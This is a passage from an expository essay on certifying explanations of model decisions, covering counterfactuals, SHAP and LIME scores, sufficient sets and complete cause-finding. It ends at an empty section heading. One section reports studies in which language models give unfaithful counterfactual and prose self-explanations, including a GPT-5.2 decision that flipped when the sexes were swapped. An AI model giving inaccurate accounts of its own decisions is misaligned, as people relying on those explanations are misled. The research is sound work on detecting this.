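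Without a check on their results, these methods fail the basic test. The test requires a guarantee, so even the single failure in 3,755 in the first row of the table is enough to fail it. The lender can easily fix this by running each changed input through the model before sending an explanation, and discarding any that don't produce the output the applicant wanted. Every counterfactual that survives is valid, so the set of inputs it changes is a cause. Some applicants may have to wait for another search, or get no explanation. The guarantee comes entirely from the check, so any other search method with the same check would provide it too.

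### Counterfactuals that language models write

A language model can produce a counterfactual without any search. Someone asks the model for a decision, then asks what would have had to be different for it to decide the other way. The answer is the model's prediction of its own behavior, and it may be wrong.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had two to four inputs and fewer than 2,000 possible cases. The researchers asked each model to decide every case to get a complete table of its decisions, like the refusal table but larger. They then asked the model to alter each case so that it would have decided differently, and gave the same model the altered case in a new conversation.

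When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, with an average of 97% on the income task. But the changes were usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave valid counterfactuals every time on all three tasks, yet it overshot the nearest valid case by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest distance possible. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such answers pass the basic test but explain almost nothing, which makes them very close to the useless method that gives everyone the same approved file.

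The researchers also asked the models for the nearest valid case, meaning the smallest change that would alter their decisions. ("Smallest" here refers to distance, not to minimal causes.) Average validity on the income task fell to 36% because the models made changes that were too small to alter their decisions. Across all tasks, the models found a nearest valid case 15% of the time, up from 3% without the instruction, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

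Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. They reworded the income task 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording, so unstable decisions weren't to blame. The models trained to reason at length could pick the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time and still did badly, so the problem wasn't measuring distance either. A better explanation is that the models weren't trying to predict their own decisions. In 30 samples of written reasoning from one DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often wrote as if another system had made the decision. However, when they told it to predict its own decisions, the validity of its counterfactuals rose only from 21% to 23%.

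These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models seem to do better on some tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their own judgement. The share of edits that worked ranged from 3% to 96.5%, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The results may differ because the tasks do. A model can usually reverse its judgement of a review by swapping "dull" for "engaging", but to find the smallest change to a house's description that reverses its judgement, it has to locate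 its own threshold.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the words behind their judgement before editing them. The edits tended to be closer to the original and to involve more of the words that people had marked as important. But they often had a lower success rate, which fell from 94% to 83% for the largest model on film reviews. An instruction that makes explanations look better can therefore make them less reliable, and basic certification should catch this kind of problem.

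The evidence on explanations in ordinary prose is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected such explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five other models then predicted how the explained model would decide a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car carry on towards four men, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the people at risk. Explanations like these are useful on average, but each one has to be checked before it can pass the basic test.

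Checking is harder with language models than with a lender's scoring rule. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer on one run may be chance. Woodward's condition allows for this because it also counts a change in the probabilities of the outputs. To apply it, we would have to run both the original and the altered input many times and compare how often each answer came up. This would give strong evidence, but not proof. In the test with 50 wordings, Llama's decisions were stable except in a narrow band around its threshold, but the closest counterfactuals lie in that band.

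## Do feature-importance scores and other kinds of explanation pass?

Many explanations of a model's output contain no counterfactual. The most common alternative gives each input a feature-importance score, a number for how much it contributed to the output. A refused applicant might learn that a past default scored 0.42 and a recent move 0.04. The applicant can't tell from these scores what would have changed the decision, but most people would read them as a ranking of causes.

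LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of two especially popular methods. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the scores.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the output. Imagine revealing the entries in a file one at a time and noting how far each one moves the output we expect. The size of the move depends on which entries came earlier, so the formula averages over every possible order. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, write the score of input $i$ as

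$$\mathrm{Sv}(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(\phi(S\cup\{i\})-\phi(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $\phi(S)$ is the model's average output over all files that match the applicant's file on the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With 20 inputs there are over half a million such sets for each score, so SHAP samples them.

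### Scores for a single refusal

The second lender from the section on causal tests refuses anyone who has a default, or who has both a recent move and recent enquiries. Its applicant had a move and a default but no enquiries, and only the default passes the interventionist test. There are only three entries, so the scores can be calculated exactly.

We count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and treat all eight possible files as equally likely. The lender refuses five of them, so the expected output is 5/8 before we see any entries. If we first learn that the applicant has moved, it rises to 3/4. Learning next that there are no enquiries lowers it to 1/2, and then learning of the default raises it to 1. The table gives the changes for all six orders.

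| Order of revealing | Recent move | No enquiries | Past default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, enquiries, default | +1/8 | −1/4 | +1/2 |
| Move, default, enquiries | +1/8 | 0 | +1/4 |
| Enquiries, move, default | 0 | −1/8 | +1/2 |
| Enquiries, default, move | 0 | −1/8 | +1/2 |
| Default, move, enquiries | 0 | 0 | +3/8 |
| Default, enquiries, move | 0 | 0 | +3/8 |
| **Average (the score)** | **1/24** | **−2/24** | **10/24** |

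The move and the missing enquiries both get a score, although the lender would have refused this applicant whatever those two entries said.

The scores correctly divide 3/8, the gap between this applicant's output of 1 and the average of 5/8, according to how informative each entry is. Someone who knew only that an applicant had moved would be right to think a refusal more likely. But a reader would be wrong to take the move's score of 1/24 to mean that the move helped cause this refusal.

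An exact score supports a weaker causal claim. If the model ignores an input, revealing it never changes the average, so its score is zero. A nonzero score therefore proves that changing the input would change the output for at least one file, which makes the input a cause on the any-values reading of Woodward's condition. These scores pass the basic test only as claims about which inputs the model ever uses, not as claims about what caused a particular decision.

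Even the weaker guarantee depends on how the method fills in the entries it hasn't revealed. Suppose it averages over past applicants who share the revealed entries, instead of over all possible files. Renting then gets a positive score because renters move more often, even though the model never uses renting.

Another option is to fill the gaps from a single reference file. If that file is empty, the three scores are 0, 0 and 1, which agrees with the interventionist test. But if the reference file has enquiries but no move or default, the scores are 1/3, −1/6 and 5/6, and the move looks important again.

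LIME's scores similarly depend on how much its copies differ from the original. If it weights all eight files equally, the move gets 1/4, enquiries 1/4 and the default 3/4. If it uses only the original and the three files that differ from it in one entry, the scores are 0, 0 and 1. The second version amounts to the interventionist test for single inputs, so it misses groups such as the move and the enquiries in the top row of the refusal table.

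### The same scores for different causes

Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed three small examples in which Shapley scores and causes come apart.

In one example, the model adds up a total and the system acts if the total is at least 1. One input raises the total from 2 to 22 and gets the highest score, 10, while the other two inputs get 6 each. But a total of 2 would have led to the same decision, so the input affected only the total. Lenders often use a model to predict risk and a threshold to turn that prediction into a decision, so a score for the prediction can mislead someone who asks about the decision. Scoring the decision directly solves this problem, and in the example the input's score drops to zero.

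That fix does not resolve the next example. One rule acts if at least one of two inputs is present, and another acts only if both are. For a file with both inputs present, each input scores 0.5 under either rule. Under the first rule, neither input is a cause alone, but the two together are a minimal cause. Under the second, each is a single-variable cause. Someone who wants a different decision has to change both inputs under the first rule but only one under the second, and they can't tell from the scores which rule applies.

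In the last example, the rule uses three inputs. If the third is absent, the rule acts when exactly one of the first two is present, and if the third is present, the rule acts only when the first two are both present. For a file with all three, changing any one input reverses the decision, so all three are causes. But the third input scores zero, because revealing it raises the output in some orders and lowers it in others, and the changes cancel. Omitting the third input from a list of causes doesn't break the basic guarantee, but telling the applicant that it made no difference would, because that is false.

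Fernández-Loría and colleagues also found the second problem in their Lending Club data. They restricted SHAP to the loan amount and income for the applicant who needed to change either input under one threshold but both under a stricter one. SHAP gave each input a value of 0.5 under both thresholds.

They also compared two refused applicants with the same top-ranked inputs. When they replaced inputs with average values, they found six irreducible sets of inputs that would reverse the refusal for one applicant and fifteen for the other. The applicants had only one set in common, which contained just the loan amount. The ranking therefore can't substitute for a list of causes, though the researchers don't regard this as a defect in SHAP, which wasn't designed to explain decisions of this kind.

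### Does changing a top-ranked input change the output?

In an early experiment, Mothilal, Tan and their co-authors tested LIME and SHAP rankings on three datasets, covering income, Lending Club loans and German credit. For 200 test cases from each dataset, they ran a counterfactual search that could change only the first-, second- or third-ranked feature. They defined the feature's necessity as the share of requested counterfactuals that the search found. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let all the others change. If the feature's value were enough to guarantee the output, this search should find no counterfactuals.

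On the German credit data, which have 20 inputs, none of the top three inputs had a necessity above 50%, and often it was below 30%. The other 17 inputs together had a necessity of almost 100%. Sufficiency was close to zero, since the search could nearly always find a counterfactual without changing the top-ranked input.

The Lending Club data include a grade that the company assigns to each loan, based partly on credit scores. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the test inputs, and SHAP did so for 73%. When the researchers asked for one counterfactual, changing the feature LIME ranked first was almost always enough to produce it.

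The necessity figures are easy to misread because the researchers requested up to eight different counterfactuals and divided the number found by the number requested. A yes/no input has only one other value, so with eight requested its necessity can't exceed 12.5%, even if changing it reverses every decision. Changing 17 inputs together would also be expected to produce more counterfactuals than changing one. And an input that can't change the output alone may still belong to a group cause. The experiment does show that a high rank doesn't guarantee a single-variable cause, but also that the ranks carry some information, because necessity generally rose with rank.

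The rankings were less informative for a larger model that used 222 inputs to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated. Changing LIME's third-ranked input produced nearly twice as many valid counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that third input was the triage nurse's rating of how severe the patient's condition was. SHAP ranked demographic inputs highest, while LIME gave more weight to the patients' complaints. A patient who suspected discrimination could therefore get a reassuring or a worrying answer about the same model, depending on which method the hospital used.

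### Can the scores be repaired?

Huang and Marques-Silva formally define an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. For the second lender's applicant, only the default is relevant. They calculated exact Shapley scores for many small yes/no functions and found irrelevant inputs with nonzero scores, relevant inputs with scores of zero, and irrelevant inputs ranked above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur in yes/no functions with any number of inputs.

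Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the exact scores with the SHAP software's approximations, and the two almost never ranked the inputs in the same order. More computing power would bring the approximations closer to the exact scores, but even the exact scores can mislead.

Their own alternative lists every minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output, and gives a score of zero to exactly those inputs that appear in none of these sets. This takes a great deal of computation for complex models. They argue that this is probably unavoidable, because any version of the Shapley score that assigns zeros this way would be hard to compute even for a class of functions whose ordinary Shapley scores are easy to compute.

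One such version keeps the formula but replaces the average $\phi(S)$ with 1 if the values in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. The second lender's applicant then gets 0 for the move, 0 for the missing enquiries and 1 for the default. The top-row applicant in the refusal table gets 2/3 for the default and 1/6 each for the move and the enquiries. Only relevant inputs can score above zero, because a positive score requires some set of values that guarantees the output with the input but not without it.

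*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes a requirement that sounds very similar to basic certification. Under "causal admissibility", an input must score zero if, given what we have observed, it could not have affected the outcome. But the definition lets the other inputs take any values. The second lender's applicant could have had enquiries and no default, in which case the move would have mattered, so the definition allows a nonzero score for the move.

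The scores that Lee and colleagues recommend, counterfactual Shapley values, meet this requirement. They differ from ordinary Shapley values when inputs influence each other. If the inputs are independent, the new calculation amounts to hiding the entries one by one instead of revealing them, which gives the same result when averaged over all orders. For example, if all eight files are equally likely, the applicant's scores would still be 1/24, −2/24 and 10/24.

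Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, measured how far the usual scores differ from a causal ranking. They trained networks to reproduce random logical formulae perfectly, then compared each method's scores with the inputs' true degrees of responsibility. An input's responsibility is lower the more other inputs must change with it to reverse the output. The table shows the average divergence for formulae with ten variables, where zero would be a perfect match.

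| Method | Formulae with only "and" and "or" | Formulae that also use "not" and "exactly one of" |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |

Integrated gradients measures how steeply the network's output changes as each input changes. B-ReX has an advantage here because the researchers designed it to estimate responsibility, whereas SHAP estimates something else. Every method did worse in the second column. In a formula that requires exactly one of two inputs, the same value can push the output up or down depending on the other input, and Shapley scores average the two effects. No method reached zero in either column, so none could offer a guarantee even on these small formulae.

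### Sets of inputs that guarantee the output

A third kind of explanation names a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. A lender might write, "You have a past default and a recent move, and with those two entries we would have refused you whatever else your file showed." The set is minimal if no smaller part of it guarantees the same output.

For the top-row applicant in the refusal table, the default and the move guarantee a refusal because they add up to 5 points. So do the default and the enquiries. The default alone gives 4 points and the other two entries give 2, so neither is enough. There are therefore two minimal sufficient sets, and the same applicant has two minimal causes:

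| Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal causes |
|---|---|
| Default and move | Default |
| Default and enquiries | Move and enquiries |

Each set on the left shares at least one entry with each set on the right. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this always happens. Say that one set "hits" another if they share a member. The minimal sufficient sets are then exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal cause, and vice versa. The result adapts a theorem from the 1980s about diagnosing faults.

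The reasoning is short. Suppose we fix the inputs in a set $X$ and let all the others vary. The output is guaranteed if and only if no change to the others can alter it, which means that the others don't contain a cause. That is the same as saying that every minimal cause has at least one member in $X$:

$$X \text{ is sufficient}\iff X\cap Y\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every minimal cause } Y$$

The theorem can catch mistakes. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook model that predicts someone will read an online post if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For a short post by a known author in a new thread, they give "short and new" as the only minimal sufficient set. But the prediction has two minimal causes: the length alone, and the thread and author together. By the theorem, "short and known author" must then be a second minimal sufficient set, and under the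 model's rules it does guarantee the prediction.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal cause. A method that reports only minimal sufficient sets therefore never reports an idle input such as renting. Each input it reports is a cause or part of a minimal one, so the method passes the basic test under that reading.

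The set as a whole need not be a cause, though. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe an election in which three people can vote and a candidate needs one vote to win. If all three vote for the candidate, any one vote is a minimal sufficient set, but removing it doesn't change the result. The only minimal cause is the three votes together. Chockler and Halpern accept a single vote as an explanation of the win, and they criticise Mothilal and Tan's definition of an ideal explanation for requiring all three.

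A single sufficient set also doesn't show the effect of changing each of its members. The top-row applicant who is told about the default and the move learns that nothing will help unless at least one of them changes, but not that removing the default alone would be enough, or that removing the move would help only if the enquiries were removed too.

The guarantee also needs the right contrast between outcomes. If the lender sends anyone with 3 or 4 points to a member of staff, the default and the move together still guarantee a refusal, but only the default explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them.

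### Explaining images

For an image classifier, a sufficient set is one or more patches of pixels that are enough to produce the label. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, ReX, that looks for small sufficient sets. ReX cuts the image into four rectangles at random and runs the model with different combinations of them masked. It keeps subdividing the parts that matter, repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts, and combines the results into a ranking of the pixels. Finally, it starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

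The researchers also applied the last step to other methods' rankings, turning their importance scores into sufficient sets. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, a standard network, ReX needed an average of 3.3% of the image to recover the label, compared with 6.5% for LIME, 28.6% for a gradient-based version of SHAP, and 66.9% for KernelSHAP. The sets were larger for a different type of network, at 16.9% for ReX and 22.5% for LIME. Finding a minimal set is intractable, so even ReX's sets may contain pixels that aren't needed.

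These sets are small, but they come with a much weaker guarantee than those of Ignatiev and colleagues. The pixels outside the set could take an enormous number of values, and ReX tests only the masking value. This can go wrong with the second lender. Suppose we mask an entry by replacing it with that of a typical applicant, who has enquiries but no move and no default. If we restore only our applicant's move, the file shows a move and enquiries, and the lender refuses. By this definition the move is a minimal explanation of the refusal, even though it belongs to no minimal cause of it. If the typical applicant had a default, the lender would refuse even the fully masked file, so the explanation would be empty.

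So the pixels in a ReX set are enough to produce the label against this background, as one run of the model confirms. That doesn't show that they caused the label in the original photograph, where the background is different.

Chockler and colleagues also found that one image can have several explanations. In a photograph of a starfish, ReX identified four separate areas, each of which was enough to produce the label. Most tools return only one, so a user might expect the label to change if that area were covered. If each area were sufficient against every background, covering one could never change the label, because the other three would still guarantee it. ReX tested each area against only one background, so the label will probably stay the same, but this has not been proven.

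### When sufficiency is only sampled

A better test would try many backgrounds. A program can cover all of them only with a logical description of the whole model, which the methods of Ignatiev and colleagues require. A method that can only run the model can test only a sample of them.

Sampling works much less well for sufficient sets than for counterfactuals. One run can confirm a counterfactual, but a set is sufficient only if the output stays the same for every possible combination of the remaining inputs, so a single exception shows that it isn't. Suppose 30 yes/no inputs are free to vary and 1,000 random combinations all leave the output unchanged. We can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations are exceptions. But there are more than a billion combinations, so there could still be about three million exceptions, each revealing a cause that the reported set misses.

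The set may also include inputs that had nothing to do with the output. Chockler and Halpern prove that, when the inputs are independent and the output isn't constant, a truly sufficient minimal set always contains at least part of an actual cause. They find no obvious counterpart for sets that are sufficient only with high probability. In one of their examples, the first pixel of an image matters only if none of the other pixels is 0. Fixing the first pixel at 0 still produces the label with 90% probability, because the label is common anyway. If there are 20 other pixels, the first pixel is part of a cause in only one of the 524,288 images that have this label and a first pixel of 0.

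Medical scans raise the same difficulty. Very few people have a brain tumour, so a classifier run on scans from the general population will almost always return "no tumour". That label remains very likely when nearly any single pixel is fixed, so a method that relied on sampling could offer one arbitrary pixel as the explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest calculating the probability from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring it to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the places where a tumour was most likely to be.

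## Can any method guarantee that no cause is missing?

For the applicant in the top row of the refusal table, the closest counterfactual changes only the default. It is valid, and the default caused the refusal. But the recent move and the credit enquiries were together a second cause, which the explanation leaves out. The explanation meets the basic standard because it contains no false claim, but it does not meet the complete one.

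Baron argues that every method with a proximity constraint risks missing a cause. Suppose altering either of two inputs on its own would change the output, but one alteration is closer to the person's actual data. Both inputs pass the interventionist test, which accepts any possible new value, however extreme. The method reports only the closer alteration, so it misses a cause. The closest counterfactuals sometimes include every cause, but complete certification requires a guarantee that none is missing.

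A method can leave out a counterfactual without leaving out a cause. In the toy model that picks an outing, either mild or freezing weather would have prevented a trip to the beach on a hot day. Amgoud and Cooper note that if mild is closer to hot than freezing is, under the chosen distance measure, a method will report only the mild weather. It still finds the only minimal cause, the temperature. The omission matters when the nearer and further changes involve different inputs.

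### Alex's loan

A missing cause matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose Alex rightly suspects that his race counted against him, and changing his race entry alone would have got him the loan. Raising his income from £30,000 to £42,000 would also have been enough.

The rise in income counts as 2.4 units under Wachter and colleagues' distance measure, with a median absolute deviation of £5,000. If a changed race entry counts as 1, the closest counterfactual changes race, and Alex learns what he needs to know. But the bank chooses the distance measure, so it can make a changed race entry count for more than all other possible changes combined. The method will then report income instead. The letter to Alex will be true, because £42,000 would have been enough, and the method will still pass the basic test. Alex could not tell from the letter what the bank had done.

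Baron's claim that race would then always be missing from the list is slightly too strong. If every change that gets Alex approved includes race, the closest one does too, however distance is measured. The bank can hide race this way only when a change that leaves race alone would also get Alex approved. An outright ban on changing race would hide it in every case, and many methods impose one because nobody can act on advice to change their race. A lender that wants to give practical advice and a lender that wants to conceal discrimination could therefore send Alex the same letter.

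A method can also omit race without treating it differently from other variables. Suppose the refusal rule gave 1 risk point for Alex's race instead of for a recent move, and that his file also shows a default and recent enquiries. Changing race alone would leave him with 5 points, and he would still be refused. Changing race and clearing the enquiries would get him approved, so race is part of a minimal cause. But clearing the default alone would also get him approved, so a method that looks for the fewest changes will report the default instead. Baron concludes that Alex needs a guarantee that covers parts of causes as well as single-variable causes, which is harder to provide.

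### Would more counterfactuals help?

A method that returns several different counterfactuals has a better chance of finding every cause. Five of the eight rows in the refusal table are approvals. The two approvals that differ most are the row in which only the default is missing and the row in which only the default is present, which differ on all three entries. The changes that lead from the top row to these two rows are the two minimal causes, so a method that returned the two most different counterfactuals would give this applicant a complete list.

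That works only if someone knows how many to request. Consider a model that looks at 20 yes/no flags and refuses anyone with at least 11 of them set, and an applicant who has all 20. Clearing nine flags leaves 11, so the model still refuses. Clearing any ten leaves 10, and it approves. The minimal causes are therefore the groups of exactly ten flags, and there are

$$\binom{20}{10}=184{,}756$$

of them. Ten counterfactuals would cover ten at most. This is also the worst case for 20 inputs. No minimal cause can contain another, and a theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 limits any such collection of groups to 184,756.

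Diverse counterfactuals work better if the aim is only to name every input that was part of a cause. Two counterfactuals that clear different halves of the 20 flags would together mention all of them. But if an input appears in none of the counterfactuals, the applicant can't tell whether the model didn't use it or the method missed it.

A method could instead drop proximity and return every valid counterfactual. It would never miss a cause, but the applicant with 20 flags would receive 616,666 approved files, most of them with more flags cleared than necessary. Amgoud and Cooper describe an explainer that returns all the changes whose set of inputs is irreducible, and only those. For the top-row applicant, it would return both the default and the pair. Another explainer they describe returns only the changes with the fewest inputs, so it would miss the pair. A program that computed the irreducible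 sets exactly for every model would pass complete certification.

Such lists are easy to get wrong by hand, even for a model with nine possible inputs. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the toy model picks the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper list hot weather as the only irreducible change. By their definition, the list should also include a preference for skiing, which would have changed the model's choice to the mountain.

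### Baron's two lists

Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first lists every single-variable cause of the output, then the groups of variables and their members, and ends with a guarantee that there are no other causes. The second contains counterfactuals chosen for their practical value.

The list of causes would help people understand and contest a decision, but it would be a poor source of advice. Sara, the applicant in Baron's loan example, might find that her debt was a cause only because the model would have approved her with no debt at all, so she would have to pay off 200,000 to act on that. Her age might be a cause too, but she can't become six years younger. The list of advice can leave out these causes without misleading her, because the other list includes them. Baron also doesn't require the advice to use the closest changes, since some psychological research suggests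 that people find typical cases more useful than minimal changes.

Because the list of causes could be far too long to read, Baron suggests turning it into a searchable database. Alex would enter "race" and see only the causes that involve it. For the applicant with 20 flags, a search for one flag would still return 92,378 results, because each flag belongs to half of the groups. Reading them at one per second would take more than 25 hours. The sentence "Clearing any ten of your flags would have reversed the decision" gives the same information as the full list. A complete account can therefore be short even when a complete list is long, but someone has to find it.

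Baron would also use the procedure before a bank deploys a model, to find out whether race is a cause of its output for any possible applicant. Baron leaves open whether computers can produce complete lists with reasonable resources.

### How many tests does a complete list take?

Baron's procedure goes through every way of grouping the inputs and tests each variable in each grouping. This repeats a lot of work, because the result of a test depends only on which inputs we change. For example, when we test the default, we hold the move and the enquiries at their actual values, whether we treat them as one variable or two. So it is enough to test each set of inputs once.

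| Number of inputs | Ways to group them | Tests across all groupings | Sets of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 562,595 | 1,023 |
| 20 | about 52 trillion | about 423 trillion | 1,048,575 |

With yes/no inputs, each set needs only one run, in which we change all its members, because changing only some of them is the test for a smaller set. The whole search therefore runs the model once on every possible file except the applicant's own. At 10,000 files per second, this takes less than two minutes for 20 inputs and about three and a half years for 40.

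We can save some runs by starting with the smallest sets and skipping any set that contains a cause we have already found. For the top-row applicant, we would test the three entries separately, find that the default is a cause, and then need to test only the move and the enquiries together. That makes four runs instead of seven. For the applicant with 20 flags, we would still need 616,665 runs, because no set of fewer than ten flags is a cause.

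A method can guarantee that no cause is missing if the model has few inputs and each has few possible values. Numeric inputs make this much harder. Twenty inputs with ten possible values each allow 100 billion billion combinations.

### Why there is no general shortcut

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if someone with the right evidence can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes much longer. It is in co-NP if the same is true of "no" answers. Nobody has found a fast general method for the hardest problems in NP, which are called NP-complete.

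Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete under the modified definition. For a group of variables, there are two problems to solve. Deciding whether changing the group could have prevented the outcome is an NP problem, and deciding that no smaller part of it could have is a co-NP problem. Halpern's proofs use causal models in which answering these questions would also solve a logic problem already known to be hard.

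Some of this difficulty disappears when we describe a trained model only by its inputs and output, because we have no intermediate variables to freeze and can test one yes/no input with a single run. We still have to check that a group is minimal, which is the co-NP part.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding even one irreducible change is NP-hard when the model is an arbitrary logical formula with yes/no inputs. They also show that a program can find one using no more calls to a logic solver than the model has inputs. Modern solvers are often fast, so finding one cause may be practical. Listing every cause can still be impossible in practice because the list may be too long.

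Decision trees are an exception. A decision tree asks one question after another about the file until it reaches an endpoint with a decision. The refusal rule makes a small tree:

1. Is there a past default? If not, approve.
2. Is there a recent move? If so, refuse.
3. Are there recent enquiries? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

Two endpoints lead to approval, and they give the top-row applicant's two minimal causes. The applicant has to change the default to reach the endpoint after the first question, or both the move and the enquiries to reach the one after the third.

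This works for every decision tree whose inputs we can set independently. For each endpoint with the wanted output, we note which of the person's entries lead away from it, and we then discard any set that contains another. The number of minimal causes can't exceed the number of such endpoints, so a program can list them all quickly. A bank that used a decision tree of ordinary size could therefore offer complete certification. (A tree for the rule with 20 flags would need at least 184,756 approving endpoints, so it would not be of ordinary size.)

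### Was race part of any cause?

Alex needs to know whether race belongs to any minimal cause of his refusal. A single example can show that it does, even if he never sees every cause. The example has to be a group of inputs that includes race and can change the decision, but can't change it once race is removed. Any minimal cause inside that group must include race. In the version of the refusal rule that gives a point for race, clearing the enquiries alone leaves Alex refused, but changing race as well gets him approved.

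Researchers call this question feature relevancy, since an input belongs to a minimal cause exactly when it is relevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) gives upper limits on how hard the question is for different types of model:

| Type of model | Upper limit on difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | P |
| Naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers, some logical circuits | NP |
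| Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | $\Sigma_2^P$ |

A naive Bayes classifier weighs the evidence from each input separately. In a monotonic classifier, raising an input can push the output in only one direction. Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ includes problems that seem harder than those in NP, because even checking a proposed answer can require a long search. The rows give limits, and a particular model may be much easier than its row suggests.

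The refusal rule is monotonic, for example, and for rules of its kind the question comes down to arithmetic. An entry worth $p$ points belongs to a minimal cause if and only if we can clear some of the other entries, possibly none, and leave a total $T$ with

$$t \le T < t+p$$

where $t$ is the number of points that leads to a refusal. The applicant is then still refused, but clearing this one entry as well would get them approved. The move is worth 1 point, and clearing the enquiries leaves exactly 5, so the move belongs to a minimal cause. If the default counted 40 points, the possible totals with the move still on file would be 42, 41, 2 and 1. None of them is 5, so the move would belong to no minimal cause. When the points are small whole numbers, a program can work out every possible total quickly, even for hundreds of entries.

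A lender with such a scoring system could therefore answer Alex's question about race, whether the answer is yes or no. With a large neural network, the lender might find an example that shows race was involved, but would struggle to prove that no such example exists.

### Searching for causes approximately

When an exact search would take too long, a program can test only the most promising combinations of variables. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents algorithms that look for the full set of actual causes under the modified definition. The basic algorithm is a beam search, which changes one variable at a time and scores how close each change comes to preventing the outcome. It keeps a fixed number of the best candidates and extends each by one more variable, either changed or frozen at its actual value. When a combination prevents the outcome, the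 program records the changed variables as a cause and stops extending that combination. It also skips any later combination that changes those variables along with others.

Reyd and colleagues tested the search on 300 random causal models, each with at most ten variables, few enough to find the true causes by brute force.

| Limit on the search | Found exactly the right causes | Runs of the model (median) |
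|---|---|---|
| Keeps 4 candidates | 59% | 148 |
| Keeps 16 candidates | 68% | 374 |
| Keeps 256 candidates | 83% | 1,331 |
| Sets at most 2 variables | 56% | 70 |
| Sets at most 3 variables | 76% | 250 |
| Sets at most 5 variables | 95% | 935 |
| No limit | 100% | 1,342 |

None of the limited searches comes close to guaranteeing that no cause is missing, even on such small models. The search that kept 256 candidates took almost as much computation as the unlimited one and still got one model in six wrong. The test was hard in one respect, because the researchers gave the search no useful way to score candidates. In contrast, a lender whose model predicts a risk score could use that score to see which changes bring an applicant closer to approval.

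But good scoring can't help much when there are too many causes. In the example with 20 flags, a search that keeps 256 candidates will eventually have nine flags cleared in each, with 11 left to try. It can then find at most 2,816 groups of ten, or about 1.5% of the total.

A second algorithm works backwards from the outcome, looking for causes first among the variables that directly affect it, then among the variables that affect those, and so on. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version finds every cause. On a model with more than a hundred variables, in which ten attackers try to steal a computer's master key, it found all the causes in an average of 1.23 seconds.

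This algorithm needs a correct map of which variables affect which. When the researchers added false links to the map, the algorithm still found every cause but needed more runs. When they deleted up to one true link per variable, it got only 40% of the random models right. The algorithm also offers little help when we can only give a model inputs and observe its outputs. As far as we can tell, every input to such a model affects the output directly, so the algorithm has to search all the inputs in its first step back from the output.

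Some of the shortcuts that Reyd and colleagues tried can also return changes that don't prevent the outcome. A lender that used one of these to look for more causes could lose its basic certification without gaining the complete one. Running the model again on each result would prevent this.

### What a partial search can guarantee

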